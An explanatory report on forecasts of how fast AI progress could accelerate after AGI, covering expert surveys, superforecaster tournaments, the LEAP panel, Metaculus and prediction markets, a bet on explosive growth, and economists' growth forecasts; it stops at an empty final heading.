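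The median respondent also gave a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. A high risk estimate doesn't imply a fast takeoff, because people could lose control gradually over decades. The organisers invited people who already worked on such risks, and the 59 respondents were only those who agreed to make their answers public, so the figures don't represent AI researchers in general.

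Older surveys have the same gap. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, asked two questions about the probability of an existential catastrophe and found medians of 20% and 30%. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports results mostly about suffering, compassion and deceptive AI from a 2026 poll of 14 researchers and a wider online audience. Several members of its panel work mainly on animal welfare or digital minds.

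In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked roughly 125 safety researchers whether they expected AGI within five years and whether they expected superintelligence in the same period. Someone who expected AGI but not superintelligence by then would presumably expect some delay between the two. But most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, and the answers about superintelligence were similar, so the results provide almost no evidence about how long the delay would be.

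Respondents to the same survey wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. Safety researchers may well misjudge their field's views on takeoff speed too, which is a reason to distrust casual claims about what they believe. Some have published detailed takeoff forecasts, but without a survey nobody can tell how many of their colleagues agree.

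## What do superforecasters and standing expert panels predict?

Superforecasters and expert panels mostly expect AI to have large effects, but give low odds to an explosive takeoff. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2070 at about 4%. In 2025, a small group of superforecasters put the chance of AI progress accelerating threefold before 2029 at 8%, and a small group of AI experts put it at 20%. In 2026, the median expert on a much larger panel expected rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, even if AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 and 2026 studies and helped METR with the 2025 study.

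### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams through four stages, explaining their forecasts to one another and revising them. Because many of the questions won't have answers for decades, the institute tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

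A survey at the end of the tournament came closest to asking about takeoff. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which accidentally swaps the sizes of the two groups, reports that superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that changed the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that world output would exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, while experts gave a 16% chance, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. Growth was measured from the previous peak so that recovery from a depression wouldn't count as explosive growth.

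Growth above 15% is a lower threshold than Christiano's "slow" takeoff, which requires growth averaging about 19% over four years. If growth above 15% would require AGI, the superforecasters' median probabilities of 3.75% for such growth by 2070 and 13% for AGI by 2070 imply at most a 29% chance (3.75 divided by 13) that AGI by 2070 would bring such growth by then. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Some superforecasters may also have expected AGI to arrive in the 2060s, too late for growth to pass 15% by 2070.

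The institute's staff also tested whether the superforecasters were sceptical because they expected computing to improve slowly. Cotra had built a model that estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train AI that would transform the economy. The staff put the superforecasters' own predictions for hardware prices, spending and algorithms into her model, and it gave about a 35% chance of such AI by 2070. The superforecasters had given 3.75% when asked directly, so most of their scepticism must have come from something else, such as doubt that enough computing power would produce transformative AI.

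Superforecasters and experts discussed their forecasts for four months, but neither group materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters did move closer to each other on when advanced AI would arrive. The standard deviation of their estimates fell by 38%, while the experts' rose by 35%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The format may partly explain why the groups didn't converge. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning.

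The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks, which would tend to raise their estimates. But both groups went on to underestimate AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so the superforecasters weren't obviously more reliable.

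### METR's question about acceleration

The pilot that METR published in August 2025 asked about the feedback loop more directly. Its threshold was a threefold acceleration before 2029, so effective compute that had been growing tenfold a year would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. If growth in computing power doesn't accelerate, the threshold is harder to reach than "threefold" suggests. Suppose that the tenfold growth came from four times as much computing power each year and algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. If computing power kept growing fourfold, algorithms would have to become 250 times as efficient every year. That would take six years at the old pace, so a threefold acceleration of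 effective compute would require a sixfold acceleration of algorithmic progress.

Both groups' medians reflect beliefs about timelines as well as takeoff speed, because the last two-year period that counts begins at the start of 2027. A person who expects an intelligence explosion in 2031 should answer close to 0%.

METR's conditional forecasts help to separate the two. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects. A person's overall probability must be at least the conditional probability multiplied by the probability of the condition. Someone who gave both medians could therefore give AI at most a 44% chance (0.08 / 0.18) of beating researchers at such projects.

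The experts' forecast barely changed when they assumed that AI would succeed at month-long projects. They may have already expected it to succeed, or thought that success would reveal little, but they didn't think acceleration would be likely even then. They did think a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, hardly changed either group's forecasts, because many participants expected AI to master the tasks by 2027 anyway. One participant wrote that novelty and open-ended planning matter a lot for speeding up research, and that RE-Bench doesn't capture them well.

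Assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close the much wider gap over extreme social effects, to which experts gave a probability above 18% and superforecasters one below 0.5%. The groups' written explanations suggest why. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change world energy use enormously. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because of physical and technical barriers and because people would intervene. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but this added far more percentage points to the experts' estimates, which started much higher.

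METR warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or thousands. Effective compute was also hard to define because no single test works for models very far apart in ability. The definition therefore relied on an imaginary panel that would judge whether two models matched, using benchmarks and estimates of economic value. Some participants seem to have understood the question differently from others.

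All eight experts had experience forecasting AI trends, but only five had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, so they can't represent AI researchers as a whole.

### A standing panel

Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people roughly every month, so researchers can see whether individuals change their minds. When the median changes between separate one-off surveys, it may only mean that different people answered.

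*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The study also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they probably gave the questions more thought than most respondents to large surveys do.

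Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between types of expert, including economists. This may be consistent with the split Field and colleagues found between company researchers and academics. Only 20 of Murphy and colleagues' 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so even a large difference between those companies and universities could disappear in the industry average.

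Individuals disagreed with each other much more than the groups did. On questions where people could express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts' forecasts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A LEAP median can therefore look moderate even when many experts hold extreme views.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

The best-known LEAP result concerns three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cancer cures by itself and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between these two. An ability counts if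 AI can do the work reliably and at no greater cost than a human professional, even if nobody uses AI for it.

The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, but the institute first reported them as the probabilities experts gave the scenarios. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal credits Yarrow Bouchard with spotting the mistake and shows why the percentage of panelists expected to choose a scenario differs from the probability of that scenario.

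Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 20% would choose it even if it didn't. The share she should expect is

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 = 0.36$$

She should answer 36%, although she thinks rapid progress has only a 23% chance. The institute scores answers by their squared error, which makes this average the best answer. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, since she thinks that share is the most likely.

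The same calculation can be reversed to infer an expert's own probability of rapid progress from her answer. If an expert with those beliefs about the panel answers 23%, her own probability is only about 4%. If she trusts the panel more, and expects 95% to choose "rapid" when it happens and 5% when it doesn't, the same answer implies 20%. If she misread the question and simply gave her own probability, it is 23%. At least one superforecaster has admitted making this mistake, and others may well have made it too, because the description of the scenarios is more than three pages long.

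The institute corrected its report, which now describes 23% as the average expert's prediction of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid". Co-author Ezra Karger defended the original question, arguing that someone has to judge in 2030 which scenario came true and that a panel vote allows the forecasts to be scored. He also noted that the report's main findings rest on several kinds of evidence. Both points are reasonable, but the 23% still can't be used as a probability of rapid progress. titotal suggests asking experts directly for their own probability, and asking separate questions about the panel's vote that the institute could score.

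Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Experts who expected less had to treat "slow" as the nearest match, and labelling such an ambitious scenario "slow" may have pushed other answers upwards. Some panelists complained, conversely, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Even without these problems, the question by itself would be a poor measure of takeoff speed, because it is about how far AI will have progressed by a fixed date. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 and superintelligence three months later expects an extremely fast takeoff, but would probably give the rapid scenario a low score.

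### The wave on AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, to study whether the feedback loop could lead to an intelligence explosion. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the wave asked about things that should change if this were happening, such as coding ability, data centres and hiring. The published highlights contain no estimate of how much AI would speed up research, so they are only indirect evidence.

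The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. This is weak evidence of a general acceleration, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. A reader also pointed out that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, although no single model had solved more than one.

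Other answers described steady growth. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is about 17% growth a year. Computing power can grow faster than power capacity because chips also become more efficient. The median value of top AI companies per employee was forecast to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030. The increase might be much larger if AI were about to replace most of the research staff, though a fall in share prices could hide it.

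Similar forecasts sometimes came from very different views. Some panelists saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically without adding staff.

### What changed by spring 2026?

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from its first wave, held in the summer of 2025. Panelists compared AI's impact on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

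The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The same people answered both times, so this change can't come from a different mix of respondents. But about 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

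Forecasts on this scale are only indirect evidence about takeoff speed, because a panelist might raise hers if she expects AGI sooner, faster progress afterwards, or more willingness to adopt AI. Level 10 is the closest to what a fast takeoff would bring. In spring 2026, experts gave it an average chance of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

The same wave asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, each group's forecasts imply only about a 40% chance that it happens by the group's median year.

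The most revealing answers about speed may be those on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. These forecasts imply that the time horizon would double about every seven months through 2026, and that its doubling time would then slow to nearly three years, assuming it reached 8 hours in mid-2030.

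The experts' medians therefore imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, whereas someone expecting an intelligence explosion would predict faster doublings. The superforecasters' medians, 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling roughly every 15 months. These comparisons are rough because respondents may not have checked that their answers to separate questions fit one smooth path. Before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the progress expected for 2026 had mostly happened by May.

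Superforecasters were no longer consistently more cautious than experts. They expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks, and AGI to arrive, earlier than the experts did. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts had, so some may simply have been correcting that error.

### What would follow rapid progress?

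In two later waves, panelists assumed either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what would follow. These conditional forecasts are more useful than the scenario vote for judging takeoff speed because they estimate how much the world would change given a level of AI progress, separately from how likely that progress is.

The figures below are median expert forecasts. The catastrophe and cybercrime figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey held in May and June. The health figures come from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which is based on a survey held in June and July 2026.

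| Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

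Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would raise the risk of catastrophe by leaving society less time to adapt. But even with rapid progress, the median expert expected most of the danger to come after 2030.

The life expectancy forecast is surprisingly modest. Assuming AI at least as good as the best human scientists from 2030 onwards, the median expert expected a gain of 16 years between 2023 and 2100, compared with about 13 years for Americans over the previous 77 years. Life expectancy may be a poor measure of scientific progress, because preventing deaths in old age adds fewer years than preventing deaths in childhood. But many panelists also doubted that new treatments would be decisive even against infectious diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep those death rates high.

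Forecasts of economic growth show a similar pattern. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades, and the median expert thought growth would reach 5% in 2050 if AI progress were rapid. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 14 years at 5%. Growth of 5% would be a major change, but far from a takeoff on the economic measures that Davidson and Christiano proposed. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%.

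The rapid scenario describes only what AI can do, so panelists may have expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back growth. A forecast for a single year could also miss a burst of growth in the 2030s that had faded by 2050.

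## What do forecasting platforms and prediction markets show?

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus put superintelligence a little over two years after a weak form of AGI, but the forecasters were very uncertain. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters thought a gradual explosion in economic growth was somewhat more likely than a sudden one. Prediction markets add little, because few people have traded on takeoff speed. Money is also a poor incentive for predicting it, since a payout would be of little use if AI made everyone rich or killed them.

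### The wait for superintelligence

In December 2021, casens asked on Metaculus how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The count starts when an AI passes four tests, including a Turing test, in which it has to seem human in conversation, and the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its training data can include no more than nine SAT papers, a condition few leading models are likely to meet. The count could therefore start long after most people would say AGI had arrived, which would make takeoff look shorter.

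The measured period ends when the media and historians broadly agree that an AI can do any task people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, or can learn to do so within seven days. These tasks include playing sport at the top level, though the AI may design robots to do it.

| Date | Median wait (months) | 25th to 75th percentile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2022 | 41 | – | – |
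| Probably early 2023 | about 10 | – | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12–142 | 283 |
| Between November 2024 and October 2025 | 29.9 | 8–120 | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 | 9–135 | 332 |
| Second half of 2026 | 28.1 | 8–117 | 357 |

The first figure comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten, as quoted in an index entry called *Superintelligence*. The second comes from *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The rest come from Metaculus itself.

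The one-third fall in the median between November 2024 and late 2026 is weak evidence that people came to expect a faster takeoff, because the median had already swung between about 10 and 42 months. The forecast on the companion question about a superintelligent "oracle" also rose from 19.7 months in November 2024 to 22.4 in October 2025.

The uncertainty has hardly changed. In the latest Metaculus figures, forecasters give a 25% chance that the wait will be under eight and a half months and a 25% chance that it will be over 117 months (nearly ten years). In November 2024, forecasters on casens's question gave a 2% chance to a wait of less than a day and an 11% chance to one of more than fifty years.

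### How does Metaculus combine and score forecasts?

Each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible waits. Metaculus averages the curves, giving recent ones more weight, and publishes the median of the combined curve. This median can change abruptly. If half the forecasters are sure the wait will be six to twelve months and the other half are sure it will be ten to twenty years, one new forecast could move the median from about one year to about ten.

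Anyone with a Metaculus account can take part. For *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a project about the next hundred years, Metaculus also set up a private group for the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. The published estimate on casens's question comes from the open community. Only about a fifth as many people have answered that question as have forecast when AGI will arrive.

Metaculus scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But nobody gets a score until the question resolves. This one is scheduled to resolve in 2200, though it could resolve by 2030 if AGI comes soon and takeoff is fast. Forecasters who expect takeoff to last sixty years will probably never see their scores, so those who expect events to move quickly have the most reason to care about theirs.

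### Why not subtract one date from another?

Metaculus also asks when weakly general AI will arrive and when general AI, which must pass harder tests, will arrive. In the second half of 2026, the median dates were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, 38 months apart. Yet the median forecast for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence was 28 months. Forecasters therefore appear to expect superintelligence ten months before general AI, even though a superintelligent AI should be able to pass the tests for general AI.

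The figures might still be consistent, because the gap between two median dates need not be the median gap. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely:

| Future | Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| C | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |

Her median date is 2028 for weak AGI and 2035 for superintelligence. Subtracting the medians gives a takeoff of seven years, but her median wait is one year, and none of the futures has a seven-year takeoff. The mismatch arises because the 2028 date comes from future B and the 2035 date from future C. With different numbers, subtracting the medians could also make takeoff look too short.

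This could explain a difference of 10 months, especially since different people answered the questions. It is less convincing for the figures from about early 2023, when the two AGI dates were 11 years apart and the wait for superintelligence was about 10 months. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion called that an inconsistency and said people had already pointed it out at least twice.

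The gap between the dates also changes much faster than the direct forecast. In October 2025, when Metaculus forecast general AI for June 2033, the gap was about 69 months. By around June 2026, the Metaculus medians were June 2028 and February 2033, about 56 months apart. Later that year, the gap fell to 38 months. Over the same period, the direct forecast of the wait for superintelligence fell by only about five months.

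### Forecasts of explosive growth

Since 2018, Metaculus has hosted a question based on Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. In April 2025, 221 forecasters gave this a 57% chance (*Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output*, 2018). Three years earlier the figure was 69%, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). It had just dropped by about four points after Christiano debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff. On this measure, forecasters moved towards a faster takeoff but still considered a slow one slightly more likely.

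The 57% doesn't mean that forecasters thought explosive growth was likely. The page for Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) lists a related forecast from 2025, in which 92 people gave only a 43% chance that world output would double within any four-year period before 2050. An economy that doubled in one year would normally pass that test too, so the 43% covers slow and fast takeoffs. If people answered Christiano's question on the assumption that growth does explode, the chance of a slow takeoff before 2050 is

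$$0.43 \times 0.57 \approx 0.25$$

or about 25%. That leaves about 18% for a fast takeoff and 57% for neither.

Other growth forecasts are harder to reconcile. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) was that world output would first rise 25% above its previous peak about four years after AGI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for world growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, with a one-in-four chance of more than 11.6%. Both forecasts could be right if growth reached 25% for a year and then faded, though few people who expect a growth explosion describe it that way. Only 63 people answered the first question and 35 the second, so the two groups may simply have held different views.

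On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the price of an answer serves as its probability. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast takeoff as superintelligence and disruptive change within six months of the first AGI. Traders put 20% on this happening before 2030 and 84% on later or never. These prices add up to 104%, an error that traders in a busy market could easily profit from correcting, but this market had only 20 traders. Because "later or never" is a single answer, the market also doesn't distinguish people who expect a fast takeoff in 2035 from people who expect none.

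Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* stood at 26% in 2025, with seven traders. Some of the site's other questions have very loose rules. For one, users vote each month on whether AGI exists, and later on whether superintelligence does, with neither term defined. Traders bet on whether the two yes majorities will come within six months of each other, so they are partly predicting how users will interpret the terms.

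Real-money markets have clearer rules but may leave out the outcomes that matter for takeoff speed. Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2030* offers contracts that pay $1 if growth falls within a given range. The most expensive range shown, 2.6% to 3.0%, cost 13 cents. The highest range is "6.1% or above", so even heavy trading in it wouldn't show whether traders expected growth of 7% or 70%.

### A bet on growth of 15%

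Five people made a more informative bet in August 2026. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The population figure used to calculate output per person includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems. The three staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

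The 4:1 odds imply a 20% chance of such growth, but the side betting on fast growth only has to think the chance is higher than that, and the other side only has to think it is lower. Even so, the bet shows that some informed people put the chance far higher than the superforecasters of 2022, who gave a similar jump in world output by 2070 less than a 4% chance.

### Why are markets bad at predicting a takeoff?

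A market price is a good estimate of probability only if people who think it is wrong have a reason to trade, and they may not have one when a question takes ten years to settle. Suppose everyone agrees that an intelligence explosion won't happen within ten years, yet a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 20 cents. A trader could buy the opposite contract for 80 cents and collect $1 after ten years, but that is a return of only 2.3% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on her stake, she would earn more from a bond that pays 4%, so the price could stay at 20 cents even though nobody thinks the probability is that high.

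The price can also be much too low. Suppose a trader thinks an explosion has a 50% chance, but expects an extra dollar to be worth only a tenth as much to her afterwards, because everyone would be so much richer. Compared with spending her money now, a contract that pays $1 after an explosion is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

or five cents to her. Someone who expects to be dead wouldn't pay anything. A low price might therefore mean that traders doubt an explosion will happen, or that they doubt they could enjoy the winnings.

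The growth bet avoids some of these problems because nobody has to hand over money in advance and the stakes rise with inflation. But the winners have to trust the losers to pay, and adjusting for inflation doesn't help if the winners are much richer by then and have less use for $40,000. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, which might have little left to do if the explosion had already happened.

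These incentives also affect who is willing to bet. In a discussion of *AI 2027*, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but acknowledged that the offer doesn't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow AGI. A reader of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* asked why anyone worried about AI would put $10,000 into such a bet when they could donate it to make AI go better. So people who expect the fastest and most dangerous takeoffs may be largely missing from these markets.

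Prediction markets on economic growth might not show the takeoff that Yudkowsky fears. According to Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky expects growth to stay steady "until we suddenly die", so people who bet on ordinary growth would keep winning until then.

### What do AI forecasters think?

AI systems can now make forecasts. Most consist of a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in summer 2026, Alexander asked one for the chance that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. In five minutes, and for $8, it produced an estimate of 7% that cited 212 sources. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%.

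Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, they still trailed superforecasters on a standard test, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026 the best systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

AI systems seem to have produced no well-known forecast of takeoff speed, and their success on ordinary questions would be a weak reason to trust one. Most takeoff forecasts are conditional, and AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. A year later, experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

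Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and it did. An AI asked about takeoff would probably find the Metaculus median during its research, so its answer might partly repeat the crowd's forecast.

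## What do economists expect?

Economists mostly expect AI to improve considerably but to speed up the economy only modestly. In two surveys from late 2025 and early 2026, the median economist forecast that the US economy would grow by 3.5% to 4% a year in the late 2040s, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. AI industry staff, policy specialists and computer scientists expected faster growth under the same assumption about AI. A few economists take explosive growth seriously. Daron Acemoglu, one of the best-known sceptics, thinks very large gains would require something close to AGI.

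### What did economists forecast?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the economists, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and two came from a list of especially prominent economists. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than those in most polls. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team reweighted their answers to correct for this.

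Participants forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, both unconditionally and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios resemble those in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Taking everything into account, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year in both periods, close to the recent average of 2.4%. That is still higher than two other long-run forecasts, which put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%.

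If AI progress was rapid, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.3% in 2025–2029 and 3.5% in 2045–2049. An economy growing at 3.5% doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The United States grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973. The median economist also gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be 7% or more, which is far below the 30% in Davidson's measure of takeoff.

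Neither period is ideal for detecting a takeoff, because the first ends before the rapid scenario's deadline and the second begins 14 years after it. Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants' forecasts may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

In 2025, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked panels of leading economists whether AI would cause "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the US and Western Europe over ten years. According to the center's *AI and Growth*, 46% of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, after weighting by confidence. The European panel answered almost identically.

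The poll didn't define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought AI would probably add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Half a point would be valuable to a rich country but is far short of a takeoff, so agreement in this poll isn't evidence that economists expect one.

### Are economists the most sceptical group?

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the same survey. Karger and colleagues published the results by profession. The growth figures are for the US in 2045–2049, and all figures except the ranges are medians.

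| Group | Answers | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Middle half of answers, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 54 | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.1–5.6% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 126 | 23% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.7–11.1% |
| Computer scientists | 51 | 15% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.8–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 54–55 | 15% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 2.5–5.1% |
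| General public | 706 | 20% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.5–7.8% |

Economists gave the scenario of rapid AI progress a higher chance than computer scientists did, and nearly as high a chance as industry and policy staff. They were more sceptical about its effects on growth, but superforecasters expected even less growth. In the separate survey by Karger and colleagues, the order was reversed, as superforecasters expected 4.0% growth and economists 3.5%. With samples this small, it isn't clear which of the two groups expects less growth.

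The groups differ more in their high estimates than in their medians. A quarter of the industry and policy staff expected growth of about 11% or more after rapid AI progress, while a quarter of economists expected 6% or more. People who expect an economic takeoff are therefore a minority in every group, but a much larger minority outside economics.

The economists on the panel gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the other survey. Some may have been reacting to recent advances, since the panel answered in February and the other survey began in October, but the two surveys also had different respondents.

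### How can a few slow tasks hold back the rest?

Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, has developed the best-known argument for expecting modest growth from powerful AI. Most production requires many tasks, and a shortage of one, the "weak link", can limit total output. His paper with Christopher Tonetti on automation is subtitled "How weak links tame the growth explosion".

Suppose it takes 100 days to develop a product, and AI makes 90 days of that work instantaneous. If the other ten days' work is as slow as before, development takes ten days and runs only ten times faster. Making AI even better at the work it already does won't help. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work instantaneous, the speed-up is

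$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, which may be the hardest to automate.

The example assumes that the remaining work can't go any faster. In practice, people whose old tasks disappeared could help with it. That would speed up machine inspections, which many people can do at once, but extra staff couldn't finish a year-long medical trial in a month.

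A tenfold speed-up is still enormous, and how much it raises annual growth depends on how long it takes to arrive. If an economy's whole output rose tenfold over 20 years, it would grow by about 12% a year, compared with less than 5% if the rise took 50 years. Weak links limit how far output can rise before someone automates the remaining tasks, but they alone don't rule out several years of very fast growth.

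Price changes can hold back growth through what economists call the Baumol effect. As AI makes some products cheaper, people may spend a larger share of their income on things AI hasn't improved, such as in-person care. Slow-growing industries then make up more of the economy, so further progress in the fast-growing ones adds less to total growth.

### Acemoglu's small gains

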